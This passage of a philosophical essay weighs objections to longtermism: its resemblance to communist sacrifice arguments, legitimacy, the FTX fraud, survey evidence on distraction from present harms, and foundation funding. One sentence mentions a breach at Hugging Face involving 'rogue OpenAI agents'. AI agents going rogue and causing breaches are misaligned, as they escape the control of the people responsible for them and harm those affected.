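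A constraint that gives way whenever the expected gain is a thousand times larger than the harm would therefore offer almost no protection. Greaves and MacAskill seem to recognize this, since they say that expected good isn't enough, but they don't say what else someone would need before sealing the town. One sensible requirement is strong evidence of a serious danger that can't be prevented in a less harmful way. That would allow the army to act when the risk is one in ten, and forbid it when the risk is one in ten million. It would also rule out Hobsbawm's answer, because the people who died for the radiant tomorrow weren't dying to avert a disaster.

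That last distinction is hard to keep. Schmidt and Barrett note that longtermists could claim either to be preventing horrors or to be promoting outcomes that it would be "equally disastrous not to achieve". Ord's definition of existential catastrophe makes the second claim easy, because it counts the permanent loss of a wonderful future as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. A longtermist who lets such a loss override the constraint can no longer object to Hobsbawm on principle, and can only doubt that the revolution would have worked.

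### Where the cases differ

So far, the resemblance to communist reasoning is real for longtermists who maximise expected value, and much weaker for those who accept a moral constraint that a tiny chance of a huge benefit can't outweigh. But the harm people suffer depends on what an argument's supporters ask for and how much power they have, not on the argument's form.

| | Stalin's and Mao's governments | Longtermist donors | A government that adopted longtermist aims |
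|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mostly peasants, whose food officials took by force | The donors, and anyone who would otherwise have received their money | Taxpayers, including those who disagree |
| What the sacrifice is for | Industry, defence and a communist society | Mainly preventing extinction | Preventing extinction, and perhaps shaping later institutions |
| How sure the supporters are | They promised results, sometimes with dates | They accept that any one project will probably make no difference | Voters might hear either |
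| Who can stop it | Almost nobody outside the leadership | The donor, at any time | Voters and courts, if they keep their independence |
| Share of resources | Investment's share of Soviet output doubled in twelve years | Whatever the donors give | About a quarter of 1% of one year's world output for the projects that Greaves and MacAskill cost |

The most important difference between longtermism and the communist reasoning is coercion. Someone who gives $4,000 to AI safety research hasn't taken it from anyone. But that point applies to donors, and Greaves and MacAskill's main example is a whole society deciding how to spend its money. Taxation for pandemic preparedness is very mildly coercive, and most of us accept such coercion for roads and armies.

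Schmidt and Barrett discuss a more worrying case from Bostrom, who asks what governments should do if people become able to build something as destructive as a nuclear weapon in a garage. He wonders whether preventing disaster might take global surveillance. This proposal and the Soviet one both rest on the idea that everybody must give up a basic freedom to avoid destruction. Schmidt and Barrett call the scenario horrifying.

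Longtermists who only want to prevent extinction can't distinguish themselves from Stalin just by saying they have no blueprint for society, since he appealed to survival too. That defence works better for longtermists who want to improve the future. Schmidt and Barrett argue that improving the future doesn't require designing distant institutions and then working towards them. Because we can't predict much, they think we should make institutions "better at getting better", for example through experiments that people can learn from. This approach is close to Popper's piecemeal reform and unlike a plan that officials must protect from criticism.

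Supporters of communism were often much more certain than longtermists are. Massie blames "righteous certainty" for the barbarism of revolutionaries, including religious ones, and adds that past sacrifices come to seem like a reason to continue. People who openly say their project has a one in 100,000 chance of mattering may find it easier to abandon.

However, uncertainty makes people more careful only if they also refuse to do serious harm for a remote possibility. A communist who began to doubt that the new society would ever arrive had a reason to stop making people suffer for it, but someone who maximises expected value can accept that a plan will almost certainly fail and still think it worth the suffering. Hobsbawm himself spoke only of a "chance" of a new world.

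Longtermists are harder to hold to account for results. By 1980 Soviet citizens could see that communism hadn't arrived. But if a project has one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe doesn't happen, we learn almost nothing about whether the project worked. Accountability has to come earlier, from people who can question the estimates and refuse to pay, such as donors and voters in a democracy.

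The small share of resources involved is a strong point in the longtermists' favour for now, since no one has to go hungry to raise a quarter of 1% of a year's output. But the figure is based on the price of today's projects, so we can infer little from it about what a government would take if its leaders believed that a much more expensive programme was the only way to survive.

### A false view or a dangerous one

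These differences show that longtermists today are unlikely to do what Stalin did. Singer could agree and still think longtermism is dangerous, because he worries about what later followers will do with it. When a reader posted Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, other readers raised several objections.

One commenter objects that the argument proves too much. In the 1970s, Singer told people that billions of farm animals were suffering terribly. A critic could have warned him that people who believed this might use it to justify killing farmers, but that would surely not have stopped him from writing about animals. The commenter adds that a fanatic can use any moral view that ranks some problems above others to excuse violence, and that no prominent researcher on existential risk has publicly recommended violence.

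This is a good reply to anyone who thinks longtermism must be false because people could misuse it, but a weaker one to Singer, who concludes only that we should look for ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now and in the near future. He could give similar advice to animal campaigners, most of whom keep to peaceful methods. Another commenter points out that some moral views are easier to misuse than others. Someone who believes it is always wrong to commit an atrocity can still rank problems by importance, but doesn't need to calculate before refusing to commit one. Someone else objects that inaction can also be atrocious, as when rich countries failed to stop the Rwandan genocide. But a person can have a duty to prevent atrocities and a stronger duty never to commit one.

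A commenter also argues that dangerous views and false views call for different responses. If longtermism is true but easily misused, we should explain it carefully rather than reject it. We should also count the harm that critics do. If people in the far future matter as much as longtermists think, comparing longtermism to Nazism may make society less willing to protect them, and anyone who ignores this harm has already assumed that longtermists are wrong.

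This is a fair point about consistency, but it is less reassuring as a guide to action, because any group that thinks the stakes are enormous can say the same. A communist in 1930 could have argued that critics of the five-year plan were delaying the liberation of all humanity. If we measure the harm of criticizing a doctrine by the doctrine's own estimate of the stakes, the doctrines with the most extravagant claims get the most protection. It seems better to judge first whether arguments against longtermism are sound, and consider later how people will act on them.

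The same commenter objects to Singer's choice of comparison. We could group longtermism with utopian ideologies that people have abused, but we could equally group it with movements that persuaded people to care about others they had ignored, such as the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights, and Singer's own work on animals. The commenter thinks it is wrong to mention only one of these groups.

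We can compare longtermism with communism by asking which features made the communist project so deadly, since counting resemblances won't settle the question. Communist leaders had unlimited power, forbade criticism, and claimed to act for people who couldn't contradict them. Longtermists have no such power and publish a good deal of criticism of their own views, but they do speak for people who can't contradict them. Escaped slaves could tell campaigners against slavery when they had misunderstood something, but nobody from the year 5000 can correct a longtermist. That is a reason to watch closely anyone who holds power and claims to represent future people.

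### Justice and the right to rule

Schmidt and Barrett argue that the case for longtermism may be stronger for governments than for donors, because governments can do more, last longer and have more than a tiny chance of making a difference. Asking a great deal of an institution is also less of a problem than asking it of a person.

But the institutional version of the stakes-sensitivity argument leaves out an important safeguard. Greaves and MacAskill say that high stakes decide what a person ought to do when no serious constraint applies. In the institutional version, which Schmidt and Barrett present as the standard longtermist argument, high stakes largely outweigh every consideration apart from how much good an institution does. Schmidt and Barrett say many people find this argument hard to accept. If it were right, it would apply to the kind of body that carried out collectivisation,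 with no mention of the rights of the people in its way.

Schmidt and Barrett then ask whether justice could limit such a government. On the view they discuss, justice is about what we owe to particular people, whereas we can have a duty to do good without owing it to anyone. So one might ask why we should worry about people who may live in the far future while so much injustice remains today. They think the conflict between present justice and helping future people is often smaller than it looks. Pandemics hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing them is also a matter of justice now. Unjust institutions tend to last because the people who benefit from them use their power to keep them, so reforming them today also helps later generations.

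Someone might also have a duty to promote justice wherever they can. If you could end the injustices in a distant country by pressing a button, it seems that you should, even if you owe its people nothing. Since there may be far more injustice in the future than there is today, this duty could give someone a reason of justice to be a longtermist. But if the duty is only to prevent injustice, human extinction would fulfil it perfectly. It is also hard to name anyone who would suffer an injustice by never being born, so Schmidt and Barrett accept that justice may not support the priority that longtermists give to preventing extinction.

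None of this establishes an official's right to take a peasant's grain. Evidence that just institutions usually serve the future, or that a harmless route usually exists, makes a conflict less likely, but it doesn't settle what the official should do when there is one.

Schmidt and Barrett find a sharper conflict with legitimacy, a government's right to rule. On common theories, a government has this right only if its people consent to it, if it acts on the results of a fair democratic procedure, or if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Most citizens aren't longtermists, so many longtermist policies could fail all these tests. A longtermist can't easily reply that violating legitimacy now would produce more legitimate government later, because most people think of legitimacy as a limit on how a government may act, not as a good to maximize.

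Longtermists can avoid this problem in several ways, the simplest of which is to win people's agreement. Everyone alive today has an interest in not dying in a catastrophe, and a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter found that most legal professionals and laypeople think the law should protect future people much more than it does. Policies with that kind of support need no special justification.

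Another response is to treat the danger as an emergency. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that governments may legitimately use powers in a climate crisis that would be illegitimate in normal times, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A longtermist could extend this argument to every threat to the long-term future. Schmidt and Barrett are sceptical, since few theorists think a government can earn the right to rule by doing enough good. They add that a permanent state of emergency should particularly alarm longtermists, because it could lead to a lasting tyranny.

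The most radical suggestion is that a state has a right to rule only if it properly considers the far future, or only if it can justify itself to the people who will live then. The philosopher Tyler John argues for something like this because we have power over future people, much as a government has power over its citizens. Ludvig Beckman disagrees, because future people will be able to repeal our laws. The suggestion would be harmless if it meant only that parliaments should include someone to speak for future generations, but if it meant that officials who understand the future may override voters who don't, it would be very close to the Communist Party's claim that it should rule because it understood where history was going.

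Schmidt and Barrett's best evidence against longtermists turning to authoritarian government is how such governments have performed compared with democracies. Democracies have better records on human rights and, by some accounts, fight fewer wars. Authoritarian governments have done poorly on the environment, which is supposed to need long-term planning. The one systematic attempt that Schmidt and Barrett know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals found that democracies tend to do better. So longtermists have good reasons to support democracy, although anyone who supported it only for those reasons would have to abandon it if the evidence changed.

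### After Bankman-Fried's fraud

The best-known case of a longtermist doing great harm involved money rather than political power. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and was a prominent donor to longtermist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

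Critics quickly blamed the philosophy. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) says that Bankman-Fried had lunch with MacAskill in 2012 and took up his idea of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to give much of the money away. MacAskill had argued in an academic paper that this could be right even if the employer was doing something immoral. Torres takes this to mean that integrity doesn't matter as long as the overall consequences are good, and thinks the fraud was a natural result.

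MacAskill replied on Twitter within days of the collapse. He wrote that effective altruists had for years stressed honesty, integrity and respect for common-sense moral limits, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought he was above such considerations. *What We Owe the Future*, which had come out three months earlier, does warn readers against doing harm for the sake of a better outcome. Working for a bank you disapprove of is also very different from stealing from its customers.

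But Singer's remark about Marx applies to this reply. MacAskill didn't contemplate the fraud either, and his warnings didn't prevent it. A follower might find a reason to ignore those warnings in Greaves and MacAskill's own figures. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves about a billion lives in expectation. No plausible loss to an exchange's customers could outweigh that, so anyone who thinks only about expected value has to object to theft on other grounds, such as the risk of being caught and discrediting the cause. Both happened, but a confident person can easily underestimate that risk.

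We don't know that Bankman-Fried reasoned like this. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. But in messages to a Vox journalist after FTX collapsed, he agreed much of his talk about ethics had been a front. The appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, and Neumeister quotes it as saying that he used FTX as his "personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on "real estate, political contributions, and investments". People with no interest in philosophy also commit frauds like that.

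Bankman-Fried's case shows that a person can be close to the leading longtermists, hear their warnings about moral limits, and still do serious harm, though one case can't show that longtermists are more likely than other people to do so. He had far less power than a government. His customers could ask for their money back, which is how the fraud came to light, and a court could put him in prison. Soviet peasants had no such recourse against the officials who took their grain.

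## Whether concern for the far future is used to avoid helping people now

In his messages to a journalist, Bankman-Fried agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Some critics think rich people in general, including many who never break the law, use concern for the far future as an excuse in the same way. This is partly a claim about how people behave, so we can look for evidence.

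Crary's main complaint in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* is that longtermists invite rich donors to save the world without asking how they got rich. Crary treats the FTX fraud as secondary. Donors can see themselves as rescuers, when they might otherwise have to see themselves as profiting from an unjust economy. The philosophers' organisations gain too. Before FTX collapsed, its charitable fund had committed about $36 million to groups connected with MacAskill. Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but denies that this makes the movement less corrupt.

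In a Carnegie Council essay, Kaspersen and Wallach worry about who funds longtermists. They give the example of a billionaire whose technology could do some harm soon and might wipe out humanity later. The billionaire pays to promote thinkers who worry about extinction, to keep governments from regulating the early harm. Kaspersen and Wallach say it is no coincidence that institutes studying existential risk from AI get much of their money from the billionaires developing AI. They add that researchers who study the harm AI products do today find it very hard to get funding.

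Karpf gives a real example, though from a group other than longtermists. The inventor Danny Hillis designed a clock to run for 10,000 years and also co-founded a company to speed up cancer research. When an interviewer asked in 2011 how he could justify working on the clock, he answered that the clock would make more difference to more people in the long run. The cancer company sold its assets in 2018 without producing a viable product. That year Hillis and his colleagues began assembling the clock inside a mountain on Jeff Bezos's ranch, at Bezos's expense. Karpf thinks longtermists, like the clock's builders, give the powerful a flattering reason to overlook problems that won't end humanity, such as inequality.

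In 2026 Torres added a charge of hypocrisy. MacAskill has said on television that he gives away half his income. According to Torres, a whistleblower at a public relations firm revealed that the budget for promoting MacAskill's book could reach $10 million, and the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism spent $18.5 million on a mansion in Oxfordshire. Torres also expects the stock market listing of Anthropic, an AI company that Torres regards as part of the movement, to bring effective altruists billions of dollars more.

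### What evidence of an excuse would look like

Motives don't settle whether people in the year 5000 matter, but they do affect how far we should trust an estimate. Greaves and MacAskill cite no source for how much AI safety work can achieve, so readers must rely on the judgement of people in the field. If those people depend on donors who profit from AI, readers have a reason to want a second opinion.

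To be an excuse, concern for the future must also let someone give less than they otherwise would. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each used to give $10,000 a year for malaria nets. After reading about longtermism, Ana gives all of it to pandemic research. Ben gives $1,000 to pandemic research and spends the rest on himself. Carla keeps paying for nets and gives another $10,000 to pandemic research. Children at risk of malaria lose as much from Ana's choice as from Ben's, but only Ben has used the future as an excuse, since Ana still gives $10,000.

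To show that longtermists take help away from the living, critics need examples of people like Ana or Ben. To show that longtermism is an excuse, they need examples of people like Ben, who give less in total. Kaspersen and Wallach instead need evidence that the public or officials pay less attention to a technology's present harms after hearing about its distant dangers.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public

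The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everybody then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

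People who read about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't think it any less capable of causing immediate harms. In the first experiment they thought it slightly more capable of causing those harms too, and in the third the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

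One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the larger experiment didn't repeat the borderline result, there is good reason to discount it, although the third experiment recruited only Americans and half the people in the second were British.

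Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so we can't infer much about the effect of years of news coverage. They could also say they worried about two things without having to choose between them. A legislator with one free week in the parliamentary timetable, or a foundation with a fixed budget, may have to drop one subject to take up another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, makes the same point about funding and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

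*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by creating hype and attracting investment. According to the paper, a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and people then worried more about where AI was heading. Even if the talk did create hype, it wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms, and companies already worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But the paper concedes that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, as can people who warn only about systems that don't exist yet and play down the harm that existing ones do.

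This concession applies to the billionaire Kaspersen and Wallach imagine. To show that such a plan had worked, someone would have to find a rule on present harms that officials dropped or weakened because they worried about catastrophe. Public surveys can't show whether this has happened.

### Whether people who care about the future care less about the living

Critics often suggest that longtermists feel less for people alive today. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, tested this in six studies with 4,032 participants. Participants rated their agreement with statements about protecting people who will live between 1,000 and a million years from now. The researchers counted as longtermists those who scored at least 75 out of 100 for the nearest date and no lower for the later ones. About a quarter of the sample met this standard.

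Participants also placed people, animals and other things in a circle of moral concern, from 0 for outside the circle to 3 for its centre. In the first study, longtermists gave present-day outsiders, such as members of marginalised groups, an average score of 1.74, compared with 1.53 from everyone else. Across all six studies, longtermists showed modestly more concern for present people and other living things, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was not statistically significant in one study.

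Longtermists in the first study still showed less concern for future people than for present-day outsiders. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, a report of 15 studies, finds the same pattern even among people who care deeply about later generations, so the public seems unlikely to neglect people alive now for the sake of the far future.

However, participants give up nothing by placing a stranger in an inner circle, and someone who rates one group generously may do the same for every group. Syropoulos and colleagues point out that their questions about the future don't mention giving anything up in the present. Their participants were also members of the public who agreed with some statements, whereas Crary and Torres accuse wealthy donors and the philosophers they pay.

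Donations would be better evidence. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) summarises findings that longtermists give more than other people to charities for future generations and, in laboratory studies, to environmental causes. These findings count against the idea that longtermists only talk. But someone could give to these charities instead of helping people who are poor now, so the findings don't tell us whether longtermists give less to the poor.

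*Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) came closer to testing a trade-off, in three experiments with 8,775 people. Some participants did a thought experiment from MacAskill's book, in which they imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and considered whether it mattered if a child cut herself on it next week or in a century. They then read the main principles of longtermism and wrote about what they could do for later generations. Others imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech.

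In the first experiment, participants could give everyone as much concern as they liked, and those who wrote the speech gave slightly more concern to present-day outsiders. In the second, 1,588 Americans had to divide 100 points of moral concern, so giving more to one group meant giving less to another.

| Average points out of 100 | No exercise | Committee speech | Broken glass |
|---|---|---|---|
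| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 |

Both exercises led people to give more points to future generations and fewer to family, friends and acquaintances, but no fewer to strangers and people in need. Law and colleagues then repeated the glass exercise with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Future generations gained one point, family and friends lost 1.9, and strangers and people in need lost 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Any real loss to strangers and people in need was probably below 0.6 points.

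Critics would expect the opposite, because a person using the future as an excuse would protect their own circle and neglect strangers. But the effects were small, the points weren't money, and participants handed them out minutes after reading an argument for caring about the future. More people also seem to have given up on the speech than on the other tasks, so those who finished it may have been unusually willing. The design also leaves out the choice that matters most for the cop-out objection, between helping strangers alive now and helping future people. Someone deciding which charity to support has usually already set aside what their family needs, so whatever they give to future people is money that could have gone to strangers.

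### Where effective altruists' money goes

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the best place to look for such a shift because it funds both malaria nets and AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced in November that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes that GiveWell recommends. This consists of $1 billion they had already committed for 2026, a further $1.5 billion for 2027, and a further $2 billion over 2027 and 2028 for malaria alone. If the money did as much good per dollar as GiveWell's grants did on average in 2021, it would save about 800,000 lives, although such large sums will probably do somewhat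 less good.

For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million. That figure leaves out biosecurity, and the foundation has since increased its AI grants substantially, so it isn't directly comparable with the billion for 2026. But Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025 says total giving rose by more than half that year. While the total is growing that fast, a donor can spend more on both AI safety and bed nets.

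Some people still go without help. At $5,500 a life, spending $168 million on nets would have saved about 30,000 people, and longtermists should acknowledge that loss. But it is the kind of loss Ana caused, because the donors gave the money away rather than keeping it.

Critics could fairly point out that the spending on health is recent and may not last. Before the increases, GiveWell reported that its recommendations would probably receive a little over 10% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2026, though the foundation also funds other work on health, science and farm animals. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls the increase in global health and wellbeing spending "a temporary surge", partly meant to prepare for billions of dollars from new donors. If those donors don't appear, and the foundation cuts its health grants after 2028 while its AI grants keep growing, the critics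 will have a stronger case.

Even then, philanthropists' choices would affect poor people much less than governments' choices would. Coefficient Giving (2026) reports that total aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, in a press release about a fund to help countries cope. Governments had given a little over $200 billion in 2024, so the fall was more than $40 billion, over two hundred times the $168 million.

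Elon Musk is close to the critics' picture of a longtermist billionaire. He had called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", and in 2025 he led the cost-cutting drive that dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency. But he defended the cuts by accusing the agency of waste and crime, not by appealing to the interests of future people. A critic can say that his interest in the far future did nothing to restrain him, but that is a different complaint from saying that he used it as an excuse.

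The conflict of interest that worries Kaspersen and Wallach is easier to document. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Researchers whose salaries depend on those share prices have a reason not to harm the companies. Yet Stan's main example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood investigated a breach at Hugging Face involving rogue OpenAI agents. It was studying harm that one of the largest AI companies had already caused, which is roughly the work Kaspersen and Wallach said nobody would fund.

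Malaria charities now stand to benefit from AI money too. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), some of Coefficient Giving's future gains from these investments will pay for nets. International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) predicts that AI fortunes will produce a new generation of global health donors. So if money from AI makes people reluctant to criticise the industry, the problem extends well beyond longtermists.

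Crary's objection would apply however foundations divided their money. Private foundations decide what counts as good with little public control, and their tax exemptions reduce the revenue that voters could decide how to spend. That would be equally true if a foundation gave a billion dollars for bed nets. This is a serious argument about democracy, but it doesn't show that concern for the future makes rich people less generous.

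### Whether helping the poor also helps the future

If relieving poverty were one of the best ways to help the far future, longtermists would have no reason to neglect it. Singer thinks it may be. His comparison with communism led him to ask for policies that help both present and future people, and he argues that if we are living at the hinge of history, lifting people out of poverty and educating them has about as good a chance of steering events well as "almost anything else we might do". If we aren't, he adds, it will still have done good.

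Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same action were best for both people now and the far future. Suppose we rank a thousand charities by how much they help people this century, and a malaria charity comes first because nets are cheap and malaria kills many children. If we then rank them by their effect on the far future, the malaria charity has a one in a thousand chance of coming first again, unless something connects the two rankings.

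This is a good reply to anyone who says that nets rank first for both the present and the far future. But Singer says only that relieving poverty is about as likely to help the far future as almost anything else. Someone who believes that nobody can tell which actions will help the far future can agree with him. All the charities would then tie on the far-future ranking, so the good they do now would decide between them. The dispute is therefore about whether we know enough to rank some charities above others for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think we do, because we can explain how finding an asteroid early makes extinction less likely, and it's much harder to explain how a primary school does.

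Singer's proposal would be stronger with an explanation of that kind. Alexandrie and Eden offer one for saving lives, but it depends on their model of family size. Crary thinks Singer is looking in the wrong place, because effective altruists who measure the welfare produced by single programmes can't see the unjust institutions that keep people poor. On this view, the people who serve both the present and the future are those in environmental and anti-racist movements. That may be right, but Greaves and MacAskill could also ask Crary to show how these movements affect the far future, and that their effect is larger than that of work on pandemics.

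### What people now alive would pay for their own safety

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they consider only the interests of their present citizens. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules.

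Agencies start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $118 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021. A safety measure passes the test if it saves lives for less than that each.

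Shulman and Thornley describe a set of measures against dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least a tenth of a percentage point. We can check the result with some rough arithmetic:

- Five billion is five eighths of humanity. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, about 206 million of them would die.
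- Lowering the chance by one in a thousand therefore saves about 206,000 American lives in expectation.
- At $400 billion, that is about $1.9 million a life, less than a sixth of what the government is willing to pay.

The programme would cost each American about $120 a year. It would still pass if it lowered the risk by only one in 6,000, and the calculation leaves out future people.

The weakest input is the size of the reduction in risk, which is judged rather than measured. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $250 billion spent on pandemic preparedness would lower the risk of extinction by about one in 2.2 million. Shulman and Thornley's figure should be higher, because it covers more dangers and a less extreme disaster, but it is about two thousand times higher. A sceptic who put the reduction at one in 10,000 would conclude that the programme fails the test.

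Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't show that their $400 billion programme does more good than bed nets. If we count everybody and not only Americans, the programme saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Nets save a life for around $5,500, so they do about fifteen times as much good per dollar for people now alive. Nets couldn't absorb anything like $400 billion at that price, since the Against Malaria Foundation has raised only about $1.1 billion in its history. But a government that paid for the programme by cutting its malaria budget would make present people worse off. Shulman and Thornley argue for taking the money from what rich countries spend on themselves.

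Their case also supports much less spending than strong longtermism does. Once governments have taken the cheap precautions, each further dollar buys less safety, and a government that counts only its citizens stops when saving another life would cost more than $11.8 million. A strong longtermist would keep spending, even if it required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments shouldn't go that far, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by nearly as much.

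Some precautions matter almost entirely to future people. Suppose a refuge for 10,000 people costs $1 billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that a disaster will kill everyone outside it. The refuge would save ten present lives in expectation, at $100 million each, which is far too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test that counts only present lives. But if the survivors could rebuild, and 10¹⁴ people would then follow them, it would also save 100 billion future lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could also count what citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations. If that were $5 a year each, Americans would provide about $1.65 billion a year, which is enough for a refuge but far less than a strong longtermist would want to spend.

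Critics can use their argument to test the sincerity of people like the billionaire Kaspersen and Wallach describe. Someone who says that humanity's survival matters more than anything else should support rules and taxes that would make a catastrophe less likely, especially as these would also protect their family. If they oppose such measures whenever their own company would have to pay, critics have good evidence that their concern for the future is an excuse.
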